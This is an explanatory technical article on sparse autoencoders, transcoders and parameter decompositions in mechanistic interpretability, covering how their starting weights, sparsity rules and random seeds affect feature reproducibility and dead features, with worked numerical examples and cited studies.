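# Initializing sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decompositions from a model's own weights

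## What are sparse dictionaries, and why could their starting point matter?

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decompositions are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. All three break part of a network into many small pieces, in the hope that people can understand them one by one. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders do this with a dictionary, which is a long list of directions in the network's internal space, only a few of which are in use at any moment. Training starts from a guess at the dictionary and improves it over many small steps. The guess is usually random, but researchers can also take it from the weights of the network under study, which are the numbers the network learned in its own training. Most of the weights used this way come from the network's MLP layers.

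### MLP layers and their neurons

A language model of the usual transformer type carries one vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out the arithmetic. In each layer an attention sublayer moves information between tokens, an MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector by itself, and both add their output to the running vector. In its plain form the MLP computes

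MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the input vector, the matrices W and the vectors b are weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of this layer. Neuron i takes the dot product of x with row i of W_in, adds a bias and applies σ, which gives its activation. It then adds column i of W_out, multiplied by that activation, to the layer's output. A plain neuron thus reads one direction and writes one direction.

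Recent open models, including the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, use a gated form. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write it as

MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The activation of neuron i is now σ(g) · u, with g the dot product of x and row i of W_gate, and u the dot product of x and row i of W_up. A gated neuron therefore reads two directions and still writes only one. Since u can have either sign, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found the two cases roughly equally common. In Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about four billion parameters, each token's vector has 2,560 entries and each MLP layer has 10,240 neurons.

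### Why one neuron responds to several things

Researchers use dictionaries because a single neuron often doesn't stand for one recognizable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features of its data than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work if features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, for instance with five features and only two dimensions. When the features were sparse, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions, but the features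 interfered, so one feature's activity affected the readout of another.

Superposition may not fully explain polysemantic neurons, because training can favor them even without it. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely, mutually exclusive inputs, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron turns on for only one input, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it turns on for two, the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

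How interpretable a neuron seems also depends on how strongly it is firing. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language-model judge ten text excerpts for each of two neurons and asked which neuron a further excerpt belonged to. The judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but its accuracy on neurons fell noticeably when they came from the whole range of activations.

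### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide one-layer network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations while keeping few of its own units active. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it by two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is an activation vector from the model, f(x) is the list of feature activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each feature (many papers say "latent") has an encoder direction, a row of W_enc that determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder direction, a column of W_dec that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Training lowers the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus, in most versions, a penalty for using many features. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. In *Scaling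 and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

A transcoder uses the same two equations as a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its error term is therefore ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes this as the difference between compressing activations and modeling what a component of the network does. Each transcoder feature has the same form as a plain MLP neuron, with one direction to read and one to write, so it is natural to copy a neuron's weights into it.

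Parameter decomposition works on the weights themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors, so it too reads one direction and writes one. The subcomponents are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few necessary on any one input, meaning that the others can be removed in any combination without changing the model's output much. They decomposed the 24 matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 were necessary per token.

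| Method | What it reads | What it has to reproduce | One piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation vector | The same activation vector | A feature |
| Transcoder | The input of an MLP layer | The output of that layer | A feature |
| Parameter decomposition | The model's weight matrices | The weights as a sum, and the model's output from the few pieces that an input needs | A subcomponent |

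An SAE receives its target as its input, while a transcoder has to learn a nonlinear function. It is not settled which target leads more reliably to the features that a network uses. Tests with known features usually score a match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the testbed of *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the output directions that transcoders learned had an average similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, against 0.47 for SAEs. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for SAEs. On its synthetic benchmark with 1,000 known features, a TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features at a strict threshold of 0.95, while a transcoder recovered 24%. The two tests differ in design and score different vectors, so neither result refutes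 the other, but together they are a reason not to trust either target on its own.

### Sparsity rules and measures

Early SAEs used ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 penalty), which also shrinks every activation. Two newer rules avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ, keeps activations above θ unchanged, and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the thresholds along with the other parameters. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token.

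A small example shows how TopK and JumpReLU work. The activation vector is x = (3, 5), and the dictionary has three features with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Each feature uses the same vector as its encoder and decoder, with no biases. The dot products with x are 3, 5 and 5.8. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 5.8, so the reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64). The squared error is 0.36, while the squared length of x is 34. JumpReLU with all thresholds at 5.5 gives the same result. With thresholds at 4, d₂ is also active and the reconstruction becomes (3.48, 9.64), which is much worse because d₂ and d₃ overlap and the encoder counts the overlap twice. Training has to tune encoders and decoders to each other to prevent this.

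The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, rescales the error so that researchers can compare it across layers. It divides the average squared error by the average squared error of a trivial guess that always predicts the dataset's average vector. Suppose x belongs to a dataset whose average vector is zero. The trivial guess for x then has a squared error of 34, compared with 0.36 for the TopK reconstruction. If the ratio were the same for every other vector in the dataset, the FVU would be 0.36/34, or about 0.01. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than the trivial guess. Values above 1, which mean it is worse than the trivial guess, also occur.

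A dead feature is one that never, or almost never, activates on the evaluation data. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features died without measures to prevent it. The count depends on the sample, since a feature for something rare can look dead in a short text. Dead features tend to stay dead because a feature that does not activate has no effect on the reconstruction, so training to reduce the reconstruction error does not improve it.

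FVU measures the error in one layer's vectors. To see whether that error affects the model's predictions, researchers replace the original vector with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and compare its next-token predictions with the original ones. The standard measure is the KL divergence, the sum over tokens of p · ln(p/q), where p is the original probability and q the new one. It is zero when the predictions are identical. If the original model gives two candidate tokens 80% and 20%, and the altered model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09.

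KL divergence and FVU can rank methods differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers and trained a linear correction on top. The result had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much higher FVU. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs apparently has little effect on the model's predictions.

Jacobian alignment measures more directly how well the computation matches. The Jacobian of a layer at a given input is the matrix of how much each output entry changes in response to a small change in each input entry. For a transcoder, it is the sum of the outer products of each active feature's decoder and encoder vectors. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the original MLP's Jacobian, with each matrix treated as one long vector. A score of 1 is unattainable in practice, because a transcoder with 50 active features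 has a Jacobian of rank at most 50, while thousands of neurons contribute to the MLP's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) suggests that a perfect match may not be desirable either, because superposition probably adds small effects to the MLP's Jacobian that nobody needs to model.

### Many dictionaries fit equally well

The three-feature dictionary can represent the same vector in more than one way. For example, 3d₁ + 5d₂ and d₂ + 5d₃ both equal (3, 5). Both sums are exact and use two features, so they have the same error and L0. An L1 penalty would favor the second, whose activations add up to 6 rather than 8, but that isn't evidence of which directions the network uses.

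This ambiguity disappears under a condition mathematicians have long known. As *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states it, a description with at most m active features is unique if every set of 2m dictionary directions is linearly independent. A plane has at most two independent directions, so the example fails this condition when m is 2 or more. For a real dictionary, the condition is nearly impossible to check because there are too many sets to test.

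All this assumes that the dictionary is given. When training must also find the dictionary, more solutions are possible. Some of the differences between them are harmless, such as the order of the features. But if two true features always occur together, reconstruction alone cannot separate them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. In an idealized setting where the true features are known, Tang and colleagues show that zero error requires only that the dictionary map each true input direction to the right output direction. When there are more learned features than true ones, many dictionaries meet this requirement, including some that contain none of the true features.

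Which of these solutions training reaches depends on where it starts. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest from the current position. It doesn't compare the possible solutions, so two runs that start on different sides of a region of higher loss will usually end at different solutions.

Sparse dictionaries can also get stuck during training. Tang and colleagues describe a case with two true features and two learned ones, where only the more active learned feature can fire. Suppose learned feature 1 responds equally to both true features and writes the average of the two correct outputs, while learned feature 2 has all-zero weights. The total error is 1, though a solution with error 0 exists. Every gradient is zero because the average is the best single output for both true features, and feature 2 never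 fires. They prove that a similar zero-gradient point exists for every way an encoder can merge the true features. The theorem does not establish how often real training runs, with their noisy gradients, stay at such points.

Initializing a dictionary from the model's own weights starts training near one particular solution, in which the features are the model's neurons. This gives training a better starting point if neurons are close to the parts the network actually works with. But if most neurons combine unrelated things, training starts from the same mixtures that the dictionary is supposed to separate.

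### Reconstruction, faithfulness and reproducibility

A better starting point could improve a dictionary in three different ways, and success in one does not imply success in the others.

Reconstruction is whether the dictionary gives back the right vectors, and FVU measures it. KL divergence extends the test to the model's predictions.

A dictionary is faithful if it computes its answer the way the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and Olah built an example that shows why. The original layer uses two ReLU neurons per input entry to compute that entry's absolute value. A transcoder trained on varied data recovered those neurons. When Olah made one data point appear 5% of the time, the transcoder developed a feature that fired on that point and produced its answer directly. The outputs were still right, but the original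 layer had no such mechanism. Penalizing the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's removed the memorizing feature, though it left some other features slightly rotated. Olah presents the note as preliminary, and it covers only a toy model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in another toy model, where transcoders that write to several layers replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts.

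A dictionary is reproducible if training it again gives the same dictionary. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) require two independent runs to yield nearly the same directions and the same activations, apart from the order and sign of the features. Researchers often compare only the directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for example, count a transcoder feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of some feature in the other run. Comparing only directions is a weaker test because two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and equal accuracy but still activate different features on the same input, as Nelson and colleagues prove.

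Nelson and colleagues treat reproducibility as a minimum requirement, because if two runs disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement proves less, and how much it proves depends on where the runs started. If two runs from random starts find the same feature, that is decent evidence that something in the model or the data led training to it. But runs that both started from the model's neurons may agree only because neither moved very far.

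## How much do learned features depend on the random seed?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features, even when their reconstruction errors are almost identical. Published figures range from under 2% to over 90%, depending on the dictionary size, the sparsity rule, the training length and the test for whether two features match.

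### Two ways to count shared features

The features of a dictionary have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 6,000 in another. Researchers have to pair up the features before comparing them.

One-to-one matching gives each feature in run A its own partner in run B. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, apply it once to the encoder directions and once to the decoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

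For each feature in run A, nearest-match counting finds the highest cosine similarity with any feature in run B and checks whether it passes a threshold. Several features can have the same partner, and the method needs much less computation than one-to-one matching. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with a threshold of 0.7 on decoder directions alone.

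The two rules can disagree. Suppose run A learned the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), run B learned (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each feature uses the same vector as its encoder and decoder. The cosine similarities are:

| | Run B: (1, 0) | Run B: (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Run A: (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Run A: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Under nearest-match counting, both features of run A match (1, 0) in run B, so the overlap is 100%. Counting from run B instead gives 50%, because (0, 1) has no match above 0.7 in run A. One-to-one matching has two possible pairings, with total similarities of 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 and 0.0 + 0.8 = 0.8. It uses the pairing with the higher total, which matches (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1). Their similarity is 0.6, below the 0.7 threshold, so the overlap is 50%.

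Such collisions are rare in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same shared fraction with either rule. Gerasimov and colleagues found a 97.8% overlap between the sets of features matched under the two rules.

Requiring the encoders to match too makes a far larger difference. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained small SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of the features had a decoder counterpart in another run with similarity above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict test on encoders and decoders together.

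### The 30% result

Paulo and Belrose first trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using 8 billion tokens. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. The similarities fell into two groups. Some features had a close counterpart in the other SAE, while others, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, were paired with a mostly unrelated one.

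After seven more runs, for a total of nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical run were still orphans, meaning they appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as runs were added, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the decline better than one that goes to zero.

Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. On Pythia 160M, overlap fell as the dictionary or k (the number of features active on each input) grew, and rose with longer training. Overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one.

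The sparsity rule also affected how many features SAEs shared between seeds. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. This helps explain why earlier work reported more overlap. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that ordinary SAEs learned similar features from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that such results, with over 90% of features shared on GPT-2, came from ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries. The 2024 paper did find strong seed dependence in SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final output, apparently because many different sets of features produce the same output.

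Some orphans are interpretable. A language model described one as responding to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted the feature's activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. On average, features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions, but a single run evidently misses some features that people can understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

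### Initial weights and data order

A random seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Paulo and Belrose kept the data and their order the same in every run, so their figures reflect the initial weights alone. Gerasimov and colleagues did the same, as did Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Lim and colleagues list the shared data order as a limitation because it probably makes the runs easier to match.

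*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) directly compares eight pairs of TopK SAEs trained on two layers of Pythia-70M, with 16,384 features per SAE and about 200 million activations. In six pairs, the two SAEs had different initial weights. In the other two, they had the same initial weights but saw the data in different orders. Reconstruction was nearly identical throughout, with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) between 0.1090 and 0.1094 in the earlier layer.

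Li counted nearest matches at a strict threshold of 0.9. The two runs with a common start matched completely before training, but only 30.0% of their features still matched by the end. For runs with different starts, the overlap rose during training and reached 19.8%. Data order alone was therefore enough to leave most features unmatched at this threshold.

The runs with a common start agreed ten points more than those with different starts, even though the common start was random and carried no information about the model. Agreement between SAEs initialized from the model's weights is therefore evidence about the weights only if it exceeds the agreement between SAEs that share a random start. However, Li's comparison has only one pair of runs with a common start, and the gap was still narrowing when training stopped.

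A shared random seed may have misled researchers in one study. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched features between neighboring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the matches probably depend on the shared seed.

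### What stable and unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated the stability of individual features, which an overlap percentage for a whole dictionary doesn't show. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, using a billion tokens per SAE. They took one SAE as the anchor and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match. If a feature has a match in 76 of them, its estimated probability of reappearing is 76/95, or 0.8. They call a feature stable if this probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

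The average probability was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and only modestly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the smaller number of stable features did much more harm to both.

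Stable and unstable features also responded to different things. Descriptions of unstable features tended to concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", while descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

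As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable fraction fell sharply, which is good evidence that stable features reflect something the trained model learned. Automatic descriptions of the random model's features could still score well, so a convincing description alone is weak evidence that a feature reflects something learned.

Their comparison of sparsity rules on the same layer shows the price of stability. (Explained variance, which they report, is 1 minus the FVU.)

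| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | FVU | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.167 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.138 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.098 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.098 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs were more stable than this trade-off would suggest. With 93 active features, they reached the same error as TopK SAEs with 80, and they had about a third as many unstable features as TopK.

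### A subspace without fixed directions

When a feature fails to reappear in a new run, the run may have missed that part of the activation space or covered it with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that the same part was covered differently. The unstable features of different runs occupied closely similar regions, even though their individual directions differed. Unstable features also spanned a smaller region than stable ones. By a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively uses, they filled 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while equally large sets of stable features filled about 80%.

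They built a synthetic dataset to see whether this could happen when the true features are known. It had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, and each data point was the sum of eight of them. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly with every seed. Directions in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly, but the subspace they spanned was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

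The difference arises because an SAE can reconstruct the contribution of twenty features in one plane about equally well with many different sets of directions, and its random initialization influences which set it learns. Any two non-parallel directions in the plane can together produce every vector in it if negative coefficients are allowed, and a handful can do so without them.

Li's results are consistent with this. Li tried to rebuild each decoder direction of one SAE by combining directions from another run, stopping once the result was as close as a single match at cosine 0.9. Only 20% of the directions could be matched with one vector. Another 51% needed between two and 32, and 29% could not be rebuilt that closely. When Li randomly rotated the other dictionary, essentially none could be. Much of the seeming disagreement between seeds is apparently the same content divided differently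 among the directions.

This mechanism is enough to produce unstable features in synthetic data, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show it produces most of the unstable features in language models. A region that fills about 60% of 768 dimensions also has far more dimensions than a plane.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues asked whether a single run contains enough information to identify them. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on a middle layer of Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each of three values of k, and called a feature stable if it had a match above 0.7 in both other runs. After a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and almost none at k = 256.

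Dead features explain only part of the collapse. At k = 256, 69% of the features never fired, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. Lim and colleagues also ruled out near-duplicate features and a badly chosen threshold as causes. One possible reason is that activations in Pythia-70M have only 512 dimensions. The uniqueness condition requires any 2k directions to be linearly independent, so k = 256 is the largest value at which it could hold.

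To predict stability, Lim and colleagues computed six statistics for each feature, including how often it fires, how strongly it fires, and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. A simple classifier using these statistics separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869 at k = 64, meaning it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 86.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Firing frequency alone gave an AUROC of 0.610. The task was somewhat easier because they left out features that matched in only one of the other two runs.

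The best single predictor of a feature's stability was neighbor crowding (AUROC 0.816), which is the average cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose different directions.

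Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-closest candidates had correlations of 0.03 or less. This is evidence that crowded features don't match simply because they have more chances to land near an unrelated feature in the other run. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions.

This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the subspace account, in which tightly packed directions should be the interchangeable ones. Both findings can be true if the unstable features are spread thinly over their region, which is possible in several hundred dimensions. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

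The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On Pythia-160M it scored about 0.85, nearly the same as a classifier trained on that model. It transferred to GPT-2 only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to that model, and it then scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2.

### What each explanation implies for a better start

Whether a better starting point can help depends on why the runs disagree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that two runs with different amounts of data converge on the same features if four conditions hold. The runs must have the same objective, each must see enough data, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the features. Any of the last three conditions can fail.

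Too little training may explain part of the disagreement between seeds, because overlap grows as training goes on. In Lim and colleagues' experiments at k = 64, the share of classified features that were stable rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a TopK variant on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that strictly matched rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. However, Ghosh and colleagues' runs may not have been independent. In two of the three example pairs they print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same initial weights.

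Longer training doesn't remove all the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features leveled off at about 8%. If short training were the only cause, a better initialization would mainly save time, and its advantage should fade in longer runs.

Training can also settle on a poor solution when a better one exists, and then extra tokens may not help. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, generated data from 100 known features in a setting where the sparse solution is almost certainly unique. Ordinary TopK SAEs from different seeds had an average matched cosine similarity of 0.57 with each other and 0.48 with the true features. A variant that learns features in a fixed order reached 0.81 with the true features, with less than a third of the reconstruction error.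 The ordinary SAEs had evidently stopped well short of the best solution, and better initialization could help most in such cases. Reproducibility can also be a misleading goal, since the ordinary SAEs matched each other more closely than they matched the true features.

A dictionary with more features than it needs to represent the data can use the extra ones in many ways, so they may differ between seeds. Very small dictionaries are reproducible. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), five runs of an SAE with 15 features matched at an average rate of 93.3%. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of features at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, though k was also twice as large in the widest SAE.

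Width doesn't always have this effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536, the share of unstable features rose from 6.2% to 46.8% in layer 7 of Pythia 160M but fell from 21.9% to 8.8% in layer 4 of GPT-2.

Jedryszek and Crook reduced capacity indirectly, by penalizing large weights in TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The penalty eliminated about 90% of the features, and the fraction that were strictly shared rose from under 2% of all features to about 35% of the remaining ones. The number of strictly shared features also rose, from at most about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of the 1,699 features left in one of the penalized SAEs). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

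The figure of under 2% is far below the 64% that Lim and colleagues found on the same layer of the same model. Their dictionary was half as wide and their matching rule ignored encoders, so the two figures are not comparable. Neither is a general measure of the seed stability of SAEs.

If surplus capacity causes runs to disagree, giving every run the same initialization would make them fill the surplus in similar ways. Agreement would rise, but the extra features would be no more real than before. Using a smaller dictionary would address the surplus more directly.

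If several sets of directions reconstruct a region equally well, neither more data nor better optimization can single one out. Initializing from the model's weights could help by supplying information that the activations lack, because the weights show which directions the model reads and writes.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized new SAEs with the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After only about 2 million tokens of further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. SAEs initialized with the least reproducible features did worse than randomly initialized SAEs given the same short training. The starting point clearly mattered, but training did not fully preserve it. Some of the reproducible features drifted toward less reproducible directions, presumably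 because those directions helped reconstruction.

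## What do random and data-based starting points achieve?

Random numbers and samples of the model's activations are simpler starting points for a dictionary than the model's weights. The best versions of both now leave almost no dead features on many layers of language models, so doing better than a careless random start is weak evidence for starting from the weights.

### The first steps from a random start

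Random starts differ mainly in how they scale the weights. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses Kaiming initialization, which makes the weights smaller as the number of inputs grows, so that wide layers don't produce huge outputs. Xavier initialization also takes the number of outputs into account. The January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a similar method, which draws each decoder entry uniformly at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of entries in each activation vector.

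Most SAE recipes then copy the transposed decoder into the encoder, so that each feature reads from the same direction it writes to. If that direction is d and the feature fires on x, it contributes (d · x)d to the reconstruction. This contribution's dot product with x is (d · x)², which is never negative, so at initialization every active feature moves the reconstruction toward x. If the encoder and decoder are unrelated, a feature is as likely to move the reconstruction away from x as toward it, and training first has to align the encoder and decoder.

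The transposed start still needs a sensible scale. Suppose a ReLU SAE has 32,768 features with random directions of length 1, no biases, and activations with 4,096 entries. About half of the features fire on any input, and their combined output is roughly four times the input plus some noise. The squared error is then about 13 times the squared length of the input. Multiplying the encoder by 0.2 reduces the error to about 0.2 times that squared length. Training can correct a poor scale quickly, which may be why the exact choice matters little. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, searched for the length that gave the lowest initial error and found that other reasonable lengths worked about as well. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports minimal impact from the encoder's initial scale.

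The encoder bias controls how many features fire at first. Anthropic sets it from a sample of data so that each of m features is active on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs. In a dictionary of a million features, each one starts out active on 1% of inputs, which gives it many examples to learn from. The sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises throughout training. Anthropic considers the initial bias important for avoiding dead features, but says it hasn't extensively tested each part of the training method.

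A transcoder's inputs and outputs are different kinds of vectors, so there is no reason for a feature's encoder and decoder to point the same way. Anthropic draws the two independently. Paulo and colleagues instead set the decoder to zero and the output bias to the MLP's average output. Their transcoder therefore starts by predicting this average for every input, which is the baseline used to define FVU, so its initial FVU is exactly 1.

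If the decoder starts at zero, the encoder doesn't change until the second training step, because the gradient for a feature's encoder passes through its decoder vector. The decoder vector can change in the first step, since its gradient depends on the feature's activation and the remaining error. In plain gradient descent, it moves toward the average error on the inputs where the feature fires, weighted by how strongly it fires. The initial encoder directions therefore determine what each decoder vector first learns, which is why an initialization that takes only the encoder from the model's neurons can still affect the whole transcoder.

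### Why features die

Many features are dead before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) traces this to activations that are far from zero on average. Suppose one entry of the activation vector is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on that entry gets a constant +10 from it and fires on every input, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets a constant −10 and never fires.

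They measure the problem by γ, the length of the average activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For random encoder directions and zero biases, the probability that a feature's input to the ReLU is negative on every one of N samples is roughly

P = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. At γ = 1 this is about 0.001%, and at γ = 5 it is about 20%. TopK makes matters worse because a feature must also be among the k largest. With k = 64 and 8,192 features, their corresponding formula gives about 94% dead at γ = 5.

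Across 454 combinations of model and layer, spanning language, image, protein and genome models, γ had a rank correlation with initial death rates of 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. After training with identical settings, almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a protein structure model. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on one middle layer of every language model they tried.

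Attention outputs are harder to train on. Wang and colleagues found that these outputs vary along relatively few directions. By their measure, the effective dimension is about 60% of the full space for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the running vector. Random features point partly into directions that attention outputs hardly use. In layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 features and 64 active, 76% of features died on attention outputs, compared with 0.06% on the running vector. Wang and colleagues consider it unresolved why the features died, because they established a correlation but not a mechanism.

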